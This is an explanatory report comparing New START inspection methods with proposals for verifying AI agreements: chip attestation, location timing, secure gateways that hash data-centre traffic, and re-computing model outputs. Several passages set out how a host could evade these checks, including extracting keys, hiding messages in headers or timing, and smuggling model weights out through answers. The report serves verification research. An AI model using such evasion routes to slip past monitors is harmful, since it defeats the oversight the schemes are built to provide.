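| Satellite navigation receiver | Host | Host's escort, with an inspector taking part | Test at two known locations |
| Camera and printer | Host | Host's escort | Approval of the view and the print |

The neutron detector had a narrow purpose. The front of a missile may carry objects such as decoys or ballast, which did not count as warheads, and the host could use the detector to show that an object was not nuclear. If the detector came from the monitor, the annex's rules for it were these:

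- **Advance delivery.** Before the first use, the monitor gave the host one example of each model to buy or examine. The host had 30 days to answer, and the monitor could not bring in any detectors until the host agreed.
- **Examination.** The monitor then brought one to three sets to each point of entry. The host had eight hours to examine them and could partly dismantle them, with the monitor's representatives present.
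- **Storage.** Between inspections, the sets stayed in a secure room in the host country. They were in the monitor's containers, under the monitor's seals, and representatives of both sides had to be present for anyone to reach them.
- **Selection and test.** Arriving inspectors checked the containers, chose a set and had up to four hours to test it. The detector's sensitivity had to be within 15 per cent of the value measured in the laboratory. The inspectors could also bring an extra set with them.

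At the base, the inspectors chose where on the object to measure, and the host's escort took the readings. The escort first measured the natural background, b, at least 50 metres from the missile. For an object taken off the missile, a reading of no more than

b + 4√b

confirmed that it was not nuclear. With a background of 100 counts, the threshold was 140. Since both figures were averages of two readings, the difference between them would vary by about √b through chance alone. A harmless object would therefore exceed the threshold only about once in 30,000 tries. A high background could hide a weak source, so if it averaged more than 450 counts, the escort normally had to measure it somewhere else.

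Vavrek and colleagues say the authentication mostly tested whether the detector worked and did little or nothing to check the counter's software for tampering. The neutron source would expose a broken detector but probably not a hidden switch. However, the host had few opportunities to install one, because it would have had to do so in front of the monitor's representatives or defeat the seals during storage. The damage would also have been limited, since a rigged detector could have passed off a real warhead as a decoy but could not have changed the number of objects the inspectors saw.

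Inspectors used navigation receivers to confirm that they had arrived at the missile silo they had asked for. The host supplied the receivers, so the inspectors first tested them at two locations with known coordinates. The host chose one location and the inspectors chose the other, from an agreed list of four. Readings had to be correct to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres from north to south. A receiver rigged to give a false position only near one silo would have passed this test. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a case, which the escort carried to the silo. If the inspectors found the seal broken, they could only record this in their report and carry on.

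### What ten inspections could find

Suppose that 5 per cent of the declarations about individual missiles are false and that inspectors choose missiles at random. By the sampling formula from the first section, ten inspections find at least one false declaration with probability

1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

Fifty inspections would raise the probability to about 92 per cent. At ten Type One inspections a year, that would take five years, even if every inspection examined a missile.

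The host is less likely to be caught if it puts its extra warheads on fewer missiles. If it has 500 missiles and adds one extra warhead to each of 60, then 12 per cent of its declarations are false, and ten random inspections have a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If it puts the same 60 warheads on 20 missiles, three on each, only 4 per cent are false and the chance of detection falls to 34 per cent.

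Real inspections differed from this model in other ways. The inspectors picked a base and then one missile there. They could use intelligence to decide where to look, which may have given them better odds than chance. But a host that learned their habits could have hidden extra warheads where they were less likely to look. The formula also assumes that the false declarations stay false all year, but a host could have loaded extra warheads for a few months and then removed them.

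Even a 40 per cent chance of detection may deter a host that would lose a lot if caught. The U.S. State Department lists deterrence among the benefits of Type One inspections. The chance of detection also rises over time, to 79 per cent for a host that keeps 5 per cent of its declarations false for three years. A later section covers a proposal to test declarations about AI chips and training runs in a similar way.

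### Checking the declarations from above

Each side also checked the same declarations without the host's help, using satellites and other intelligence systems, which treaties call "national technical means". The treaty banned both sides from interfering with these systems, for instance by blinding or jamming a satellite. It also banned concealment that would impede verification, except for the usual covers and shelters at missile bases.

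The notifications made the satellites more useful. With 48 hours' notice that a missile was about to leave the factory, the other country could try to photograph the departure and then look for the missile at its destination. Months later, an inspector might read its identifier at a base. A host that wanted to add a secret missile to its force would have had to move it out of the factory unseen and keep it away from any place inspectors might visit. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* calls such overlapping rules an "interlocking web" that can deter cheating, make it more expensive or reveal it sooner.

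Satellites were least useful for checking the warhead limit, because the warheads sit inside the missile. Counting them required an inspector, and the host had to let the inspector in.

### From a pause to a suspension

The two countries agreed to halt inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access. The United States replied that Russian inspectors had the visas and flight routes they needed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. In November Russia called off a meeting of the joint commission that dealt with treaty disputes.

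On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that he made resuming participation conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine and on France and Britain joining arms control talks. Russia stopped sending data and notifications a week later but said it would stay within the treaty's limits.

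The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in kind by withholding its data update that March, stopping its treaty notifications in June, and no longer admitting Russian inspectors. It continued to give notice of missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement requires (U.S. State Department, 2023).

Without Russian declarations or inspections, American estimates became less certain. In its report for 2024, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but judged that Russia had probably been close to 1,550 warheads for much of the year and might have slightly exceeded that number at times. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) notes that this assessment relied on national technical means. Satellites and other intelligence could thus rule out a large violation but not a small one. Inspections would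 have narrowed the uncertainty, but the State Department acknowledged that they would not have removed it.

### After the treaty

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States gave no formal answer before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Axios reported that overnight talks had left open the possibility that both countries would keep to the limits, though neither president had approved this. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, later said Moscow would keep to them if Washington did. According to the news report *State Department Official*, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to do so.

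Trump wanted a better agreement that included China, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* records that American officials called in February for multilateral talks. On the day New START expired, China's foreign ministry said it would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations for the time being.

Each country can still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers from space, and the two still notify each other of missile launches. But neither receives a list of the other's warheads by base, a report when a missile is removed from its launcher or an identifier to look for. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told Dumbacher that intelligence estimates would cover a wider range of possibilities and that commanders would probably ask for more weapons as a result.

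The range could become wide. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines without building new missiles. The treaty's ban on interfering with satellites has also lapsed, so the remaining source of information has less protection. One of the federation's authors has proposed an agreement that would rely on satellites and other remote sensing, without inspectors. It could cover launchers and bombers, but counting the warheads inside a missile would remain difficult.

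New START's procedures gave a monitor many ways to test a declaration but no way to make the host provide one. Defenders of such treaties can reply that a refusal is at least visible, and Russia's refusal in 2023 was unmistakable. Putin announced Russia's suspension of the treaty in a speech, and Russia then missed a fixed deadline. *New START data as of March 2023* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2023) records that the State Department published the next set of totals with "Not provided" in Russia's column. By contrast, when five Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data in 2019, a network fault was a possible explanation.

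The refusal did not show that Russia was cheating, since Putin had given a political reason for it and the American assessment found no large violation. Russia lost its own access to American data and bases as a result, but this was not enough to change its decision. An auditor would have even less leverage over an AI developer, because it would have nothing of its own to withhold.

Russia's refusals were also visible only because the treaty set deadlines for answering, and those deadlines ended when it expired in February 2026. The State Department's annual compliance reports, which had made the refusals public, ended with the treaty too, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t*.

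## Chips that report on their own use

An AI chip can be identified by a secret key inside its circuits. The key is much harder to duplicate than the identifier on a New START missile, which a host could have copied onto a second missile. The chip uses the key to sign reports about itself, which a monitor can check from another continent. This is called remote attestation, and many proposals for verifying AI agreements depend on it. The difficulty is that the host owns the chip, the server around it and the building.

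### From a secret key to a signed report

Chip makers differ in the details, but attestation generally has four steps:

1. During manufacture, the chip receives or generates a secret key. The maker signs a certificate which states that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can change hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on.
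3. The monitor sends a random number, and the chip signs the number together with the hashes. The host therefore can't send last month's report again.
4. The monitor checks that the certificate comes from the maker, that the signature matches the key, and that the hashes match those of approved software.

In a common version of the second step, the chip keeps one running value, R, and updates it for each program it loads:

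new R = H(old R, h)

Here h is the hash of the program and H is the hash function. If someone alters the first of three programs, R is wrong after the first update and stays wrong after the other two. The altered program cannot correct R, because the chip allows R to change only through this kind of update.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for operators of its data-centre chips, is a working example. A program on the operator's computer collects signed measurements from each chip and sends them to an Nvidia server. The server compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. The operator sees a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. The check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on older Hopper chips, which can still use the service's other functions.

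A pass is good evidence that a genuine chip started with approved firmware. An outside monitor who saw only the pass would still have to trust Nvidia about that, and would not know what the chip did next.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment extends the protection to programs while they run. It is a part of a processor that encrypts a program's memory and shuts out all other software, including the operating system. Chip makers developed these environments mainly for customers who rent computers. A hospital, for example, can check the attestation to confirm that the environment is running the right program before sending its patient records. The cloud company's staff operate the machine but cannot read the records. Nvidia calls its version Confidential Computing.

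The same tool could help two parties that distrust each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests letting the processor run only code that both have approved, so that neither sees the other's secrets. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic tried this kind of shared checking on AI. A later section covers such evaluations.

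A monitor who accepts such a chip's reports has to trust at least four parties:

- the designer, who could have left a hidden way to read the key
- the factory, which could alter the circuits or keep copies of the keys
- the author of the firmware, who could release a version that reports false hashes
- the holder of the key that signs certificates, who could certify a fake chip.

For an Nvidia chip, Nvidia fills three of these roles, and the factory usually belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company. An American regulator checking an American developer might accept this arrangement. A Chinese monitor checking the same developer would have to believe that an American company would resist pressure from its government. An American monitor would have the same problem if a Chinese developer used Huawei chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers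 it unlikely that rival states would rely on commercial vendors in this way.

### When the owner is the adversary

The cloud company in the hospital example may employ a dishonest technician, but it could lose customers and has little reason to spend months taking apart its own processors. A host that wants to hide a training run has a reason to do so, and it can move a server to a laboratory and work on it for as long as it likes.

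In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from processors then on sale. Intel and AMD have both said that such physical attacks fall outside their threat models, the dangers they design their products to resist. A product can therefore meet its maker's specification and still be unsuitable for monitoring its owner. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development, similarly says in its *Summary* that current protections on AI chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

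A host with a chip's key can sign reports in the chip's name on any ordinary computer while the chip does something else. If the monitor accepts any valid key without checking which chip it belongs to, the host could use one stolen key to sign reports for a whole data centre. If the monitor keeps a register of keys, it can reject duplicates, and the host has to extract a key from every chip it wants to hide. If extraction takes a technician two days per chip, hiding 10,000 chips would take 20,000 working days, or about a year for 80 technicians. That would probably deter a company but not a determined state.

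Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often make up for weak technology. Inspectors who visit the data centre, or cameras that watch it, make it harder to remove a server. The tamper-detecting enclosures in some proposals serve the same purpose. With any of these measures, the monitor loses much of the convenience of checking the chip remotely.

### Where a chip is

Location is the simplest thing for a chip to help prove. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance in kilometres is therefore at most

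300 × t / 2.

A reply that reaches a server in Singapore after 4 milliseconds must have come from within 600 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. The host can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer. *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore describes the method as harder to fool than satellite navigation, though much less precise. The host could still get around it by extracting the chip's key and putting it in a computer in Singapore, and Scher and Thiergart identify this as the main security problem.

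Real signals travel through glass fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light and take indirect routes, so the measured delay only narrows the chip's location to a rather large area. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, a round-trip timing error of a third of a millisecond is enough to cause an error of that size. This accuracy is good enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, which is mostly what an export regulator wants to know. An inspector would still have to visit to find out whether a chip is in the declared building or in another one across town.

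CSET compared timed messages with inspections in person, by post and by video, and with inventory software. It also considered locating chips from satellite signals or from the networks they connect to. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only timed messages and in-person inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more smuggled chips per dollar than timed messages in any of them. Feldgoise nevertheless said that timed messages had serious limitations, and recommended inspections as a supplement.

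A smuggled chip may also not respond at all. The monitor then needs a list of every chip that should be responding and a way to tell smuggled chips from broken ones. If one chip in 200 is offline for ordinary reasons, a fleet of 100,000 has 500 silent chips on any given day, and a few dozen smuggled ones would not stand out at first. They should become easier to spot over several weeks, as the other silent chips are repaired and start responding again.

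Even a correct location may do little to verify the developer's claim. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. The signal delay would be the same either way.

### How much a chip ran, and what kind of work

A counter inside the chip could sign the number of operations the chip had performed, which would improve the records used in compute accounting. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already shows utilisation and power use. But the program that collects these figures runs on the operator's computer, and Nvidia describes the chip's signature as covering only the integrity check. An operator who altered the program could presumably send false utilisation figures alongside a genuine report on the firmware.

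The type of work is harder to establish. Training and answering users' questions (inference) draw power in different patterns, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise one as the other. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Large training runs spread a model over many chips, which repeatedly exchange corrections to its weights, whereas a model answering questions mainly sends out text. For a model with a trillion weights, one set of corrections at two bytes each comes to 2 trillion bytes. An answer of a thousand words takes perhaps 6,000 bytes, so the corrections are more than 300 million times larger. A group of 128 chips could therefore have fast internal connections and a very slow external one, which would be enough to send text but hardly enough to join a large training run. This gap will narrow as developers learn to train models with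 less communication, a trend that Scher and Thiergart list among the main difficulties for verification.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would go further by pairing each AI chip with a second processor in a secure enclosure. The enclosure might destroy the chip if it detects tampering. The second processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory and compare them with the job the host had declared. It could also control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. The second processor's work would be less demanding than the AI chip's, so MIRI thinks it could be easier to secure.

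*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds offline licensing, in which a chip would need a licence to keep running. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives a detailed design. Each chip would contain many copies of a small security circuit, which checks the signature on a licence and uses a fresh random number to reject old licences. An attacker would have to defeat many of these circuits instead of one. The design uses standard components but is meant for the next generation of chips and could not be added to those already installed.

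Cankaya doubts that totals are enough, however well a chip protects them. A signed total, such as the number of operations in a training run or the share of computing used for training, reveals little about whether a host used an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Totals would be much more useful for an agreement that only limits the size of training runs.

### What operators can use in late 2026

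The table compares what Nvidia's service offers with what researchers have proposed.

| What the chip reports | Nvidia's service in December 2026 | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware | Signed check on the two newest generations | A check that withstands a hostile owner |
| Location | Estimate based on signal delay | The same, with better protection for the key |
| Amount of use | Figures collected by software on the operator's computer | A count signed by secure hardware |
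| Type of work | No signed report | Memory snapshots compared with the declared job |

The location estimate dates from the first version of Nvidia's software in December 2025, when PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* described it as about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its internet address. The service was optional at the time. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced an expanded compliance programme that will make the service compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but it gave no date for the requirement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that the service already covers more than 100,000 chips and that its records are used in audits by the US Commerce Department. Tavenner cites one estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled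 into China in 2024 and 2025, several times the number the service covers.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. A sales executive at one of Nvidia's partners told Martin that his company would gladly install the software if it helped customers get approval for chips. This gives neoclouds a commercial reason to cooperate that a state accused of breaking a treaty would not have.

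The flexible guarantees still exist only as a design. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably develop and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years have passed, and Nvidia has not offered anything of the kind.

American law may soon require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its central requirement, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, is that advanced chips have "chip security mechanisms" before export. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the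 bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that they could do it.

The bill leaves open how strong the check would be. The Commerce Department could choose timed messages, inspections or assurances from companies, which no instrument would verify. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version passed by a House committee in March calls only for "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for. New START's inspectors, by contrast, did not name the base they would inspect until they had landed. The committee's version would also give the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

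On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The measure was not yet law when Faisal reported this the next day, but it had a good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

### China's questions about the H20

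A host may fear that a chip able to report on itself will report more than the parties agreed, or that someone abroad can switch it off. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, raised this concern on 31 July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip. These were said to be hidden ways to track the chip or shut it down remotely. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with performance low enough to satisfy American export rules. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, but it published no technical evidence with its summons. Schneier on Security covered the accusation in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025).

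Nvidia denied the accusation. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit any such control. He distinguished controls fixed in the hardware from optional software that the owner can turn off, like the feature that finds a lost phone. Nvidia repeated the denial in December, when it announced the monitoring service, and said that customers would install the software themselves and that the software could not change a chip's settings. It later published the source code of the program that runs on the operator's computer, as it had promised.

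Because that program's code is open source, the host can check what it collects, much as the host could read every message from Simmons's seismic sensors. But the open source code does not cover the chip's circuits and firmware, where a backdoor would be. Nvidia could not have settled the dispute by sending Beijing more documents either, because no known inspection can prove that such a complex chip has no hidden functions.

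China had some reason for suspicion, even without evidence against the H20. Later in August, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quoted a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips. The trackers were in the shipments, not in the chips' circuits, so they do not support the accusation against Nvidia, but they do show that Washington was willing to track hardware without telling the buyer. A month later, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* described how a chip could be designed not to work without a licence.

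Beijing objected again in July 2026, when Congress moved to include the Chip Security Act and two other export measures in the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A host with such worries can switch to domestic chips, but a foreign monitor would then have more reason to distrust the chips' signed reports.

### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

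One solution would be a chip that both sides have reason to trust. Supporters want open designs that anyone can study and factories whose work outsiders can check. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by the blockchain research company Flashbots, describes a verifiable supply chain as "within reach". Engineers would design the chip so that an examiner can tell whether its embedded keys are trustworthy, obtain a reliable blueprint, and compare finished chips with it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes combining narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres with one data centre that all sides have verified. It describes this as possible within a few years, given a serious effort.

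Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, recommends that the field give this work a much lower priority, partly because treaty engineers, in Cankaya's account, have managed it only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the distribution of trace chemicals in its silicon. This adds no circuits and doesn't alter the layout, and even an electron microscope will rarely reveal it. A trusted main processor would not be enough either, because the component that turns light from a fibre into data contains its own complex processor. Cankaya also wants a system that the parties could install within weeks or months of an agreement, and a new kind of chip would take years.

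The best evidence on manufacturing comes from *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They traced how an attacker could interfere with a chip at each stage from design to production, and assessed the known defences. No single technique gave enough protection, so they propose several layers of defence, with the strictest checks reserved for chips where an attack would do most harm. Neutral authorities would carry out the verification, and factories would share data in ways that protect their trade secrets.

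These findings count against any plan that relies on a single inspection method. They don't show that several methods combined would fail, and Ilhan and colleagues expect a combination to work even between geopolitical rivals. But their paper is a survey of techniques, and nobody has yet presented a chip made this way to two hostile governments. The proposal also offers several levels of assurance, and the parties would still have to decide how much is enough. A government that suspects its rival's intelligence service of infiltrating the factory may not accept even the strictest level.

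Cankaya's alternative is to let each side use a computer that it alone trusts, and have the computers check each other:

1. A passive splitter, in which two strands of glass fibre are fused together, sends the same data to the host's computer and the monitor's computer. It contains no electronics, so both sides can examine it under a microscope.
2. Both computers do the same calculation, and a result may leave the building only if their answers match.
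3. The host's equipment receives the outgoing message and sends it again as a new light signal, at a time of the host's choosing. This removes anything the monitor's computer might have hidden in the timing or the light.
4. Another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the monitor's computer, which can confirm that the host has not changed the message.

The principle is the same as in Simmons's chained signing units for seismic sensors, but these computers must also repeat some of the host's AI work, which takes powerful and therefore complicated processors. Cankaya would put each processor under the control of a much simpler device that is easier to secure.

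The monitor's computer could still leak one bit to the monitor by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which would block the result. Cankaya suggests an agreed limit on such faults. A hundred faults would leak too little to help steal a model with trillions of weights, but even one could answer a yes-or-no question about a secret.

Disagreements between the computers could cause more trouble, because a mismatch might mean that the host cheated, the monitor cheated, or a cosmic ray flipped a bit. The system won't deter anyone if the parties accept technical excuses too readily, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every fault as a violation. Cankaya wants them to measure the normal rate of false alarms in advance and agree on how to investigate the remaining mismatches, but leaves the procedure to others. The design also needs guards or cameras around the equipment, and each side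 must be able to make or obtain processors it trusts. Cankaya acknowledges that even those are hard to secure against every software attack.

The two approaches are partly compatible, because better checks on manufacturing would also help each country secure the simple devices it needs for Cankaya's scheme. The main disagreement is about whether an agreement could wait for a jointly trusted chip. Oxford Martin AIGI's *Publications* lists the manufacturing study under 14 April 2026. Two weeks later the same institute published the fingerprinting proposal by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, which needs no processor that both sides trust.

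## Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

Most hidden computations are of little use to a host until the results leave the data centre, so Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the centre's external links instead of its chips. A Secure Gateway Device on every link would hash all traffic and send the monitor only the hashes. The host would keep the originals and have to produce any that the monitor later requested. The branching boxes on nuclear operators' scales gave inspectors the readings, whereas this monitor would hold hashes that commit the host to the traffic's contents without revealing them.

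### What the gateway does

Data cross the internet in packets. Each packet has contents and a header, which holds addresses and delivery details. Packets normally reach a data centre in encrypted form, and a machine near the entrance decrypts them. Cankaya and colleagues would put the gateway between that machine and the AI servers, where it can hash the decrypted contents. It has three jobs:

1. It overwrites the header fields that a sender can fill in freely, since a free field could carry a hidden message. Specialists call a device that does this an active warden.
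2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals as little as possible.
3. It hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the hash to the monitor over a separate fibre.

Some of the overwritten fields need unpredictable values, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack a connection. But a party that chose the values could hide a message in them, so the two sides produce them together, using a method cryptographers call a coin flip. Each side's device picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it. After both have committed, they reveal the numbers and combine them digit by digit, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. If the host picked 1011 and the monitor 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side picked at random, the result is random, and neither side can steer it. The devices prepare these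 numbers in bulk so that packets aren't delayed.

The parties also have to agree on how many packets go into each hash. If the group is too small, the monitor could guess its contents, because chatbots often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model chooses each token from around 200,000 possibilities, so if a hash covered a single token in otherwise predictable packaging, the monitor could hash every possibility and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip, running for a month, could recover passages of ordinary text just under seven tokens long. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in a packet or hashing a larger group, such as 100 packets, together. However, larger groups take more work to check. If one hash covered a whole month of traffic, the parties would have to repeat a month's work to check it.

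Storing the recorded traffic is affordable even on pessimistic assumptions. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second with 200 bytes of packaging per token, sends out 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1,260 million gigabytes a year. The hard drives to hold a year of this traffic would cost around €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Most of those bytes are repeated packaging, so a sensible system would store far less.

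### Why no processor needs the trust of both sides

The monitor's hashing device handles all of the host's traffic in readable form, which the host would normally not accept. To make this tolerable, the design uses the passive splitters described in the previous section, which give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends.

| Part of the gateway | How the parties check it |
|---|---|
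| Header scrubber | Both compare its output with the agreed random numbers |
| Random-number devices | Each side supplies one, and the commitments bind both |
| Hashing device | The host computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic |
| Device that re-times the hashes | The monitor compares the hashes that went in with those that came out |

If the monitor's device added even one digit to a hash, the host would see that the hash didn't match its own. The host re-times the hashes, as in the previous section's scheme, but can't alter one without the monitor noticing. To cheat undetected, either party would need the other's equipment to fail at the same moment, much as forging Simmons's chained signatures would require every party's help.

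Both sides do have to trust the splitters and the optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction. Nobody can determine whether a complex chip has a hidden function, but these parts are pieces of glass with no processor, so they are much easier to check.

### One request, from the fibre to the verdict

The gateway produces only hashes. Cankaya describes what would happen to them in a wider proposal for checking AI work between rival states. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract:

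1. The request and the answer cross the gateway along with everything else. The gateway does not single them out or interpret them.
2. The hash goes to both parties, who store it and note when it arrived. The gateway sends no times of its own, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide information.
3. The host keeps the original traffic, the technical details needed to repeat the calculation, and a list of which hashes belong to which items.
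4. Weeks later, the monitor picks that hash at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a secure room inside the host's facility.
5. The host supplies the original to the room, which contains at least three separate computer systems. The host trusts one, the monitor another and a third party the third. Each system hashes the original and compares the result with the commitment.
6. Each system runs the declared model on the request again and compares the answer with the recorded one.
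7. Each then applies the agreed rules, for instance by checking whether the model is on an approved list.
8. If all the systems reach the same verdict, a short message leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, it might contain only the hash.

The contract never leaves the building, and no employee of the monitor reads it. The room is an information barrier, like a warhead detector, but it is much larger and its computers perform a far harder task than comparing two spectra.

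The fast AI chips that do this job need not be trustworthy, because each works under a simpler device, as in Cankaya's scheme in the previous section. The simpler device gives the chip the inputs but never the answer the host recorded. A rigged chip therefore can't copy that answer and has to do the calculation correctly to pass.

The monitor can also recheck old records with better software. A host that disguised forbidden work would therefore have to evade both the checks in use at the time and any that the parties adopt while the records still exist.

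How often the monitor has to do this follows from the sampling formula in the first section. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges find at least one with probability

1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96 per cent.

If the host falsifies only 0.01 per cent, the probability of detection drops to 27 per cent, and the monitor needs 32,000 challenges to bring it back to 96 per cent. Cankaya relies on deterrence here, because a single failed audit would expose a host that wants to keep its cheating secret.

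### Why a repeated calculation may not match

Step 6 assumes that the same model always gives the same answer to the same request, which is often untrue. Some of the variation is deliberate, because models usually choose each token using random numbers to vary the wording. The host can easily deal with this variation by recording the seed, the starting value from which a computer generates those numbers.

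The rest of the variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they split each sum among many circuits, and the order of the additions depends on how they split it. The split depends on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together, which changes from moment to moment.

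The differences are tiny, but two tokens sometimes have almost equal scores, and rounding then decides which one the model picks. Everything after that token may differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and produced 80 different outputs.

If rounding can make honest answers differ from the re-computed ones, a host can tell the monitor that a dishonest answer differs only because of rounding.

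### Checking answers that nearly match

One response is to measure how large a difference rounding can plausibly cause. The checker feeds the recorded answer through the model and computes which token the model would have picked at each position, instead of generating a new answer, so one early difference can't affect the rest of the comparison. This is also three to five times faster than generating one, because the chip can process all the positions at once.

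In the method that Karvonen and colleagues tested, each possible token gets a score, which is the model's own preference for it plus a random amount that depends on the seed. The model picks the token with the highest score. The checker computes

d = (highest score) − (score of the recorded token).

If the recorded token is the checker's highest-scoring token, d is 0. If the highest score is 8.31 and the recorded token scores 8.30, d is 0.01, which could easily be due to rounding. If the recorded token scored only 5.10, rounding would be an unlikely explanation. The checker averages d over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

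With the seed fixed, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. The team then tested whether the method could detect a provider that secretly ran a cheaper version of the model, with each weight compressed to 4 bits. After 300 tokens, it distinguished the cheaper version from the original with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A second method, which compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens. But those fingerprints show only that the text and the calculation are consistent, so a host could write any text it liked and compute matching fingerprints afterwards.

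The first method worked less well when the honest runs came from different types of chip. For one Qwen model, the wider range of honest results made it hard to detect a small change in how much randomness the provider used. The test is therefore more sensitive if the monitor knows exactly which chips ran the model.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to an attacker who controls the server and wants to smuggle the model's weights out in its answers. For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the information that could escape to less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

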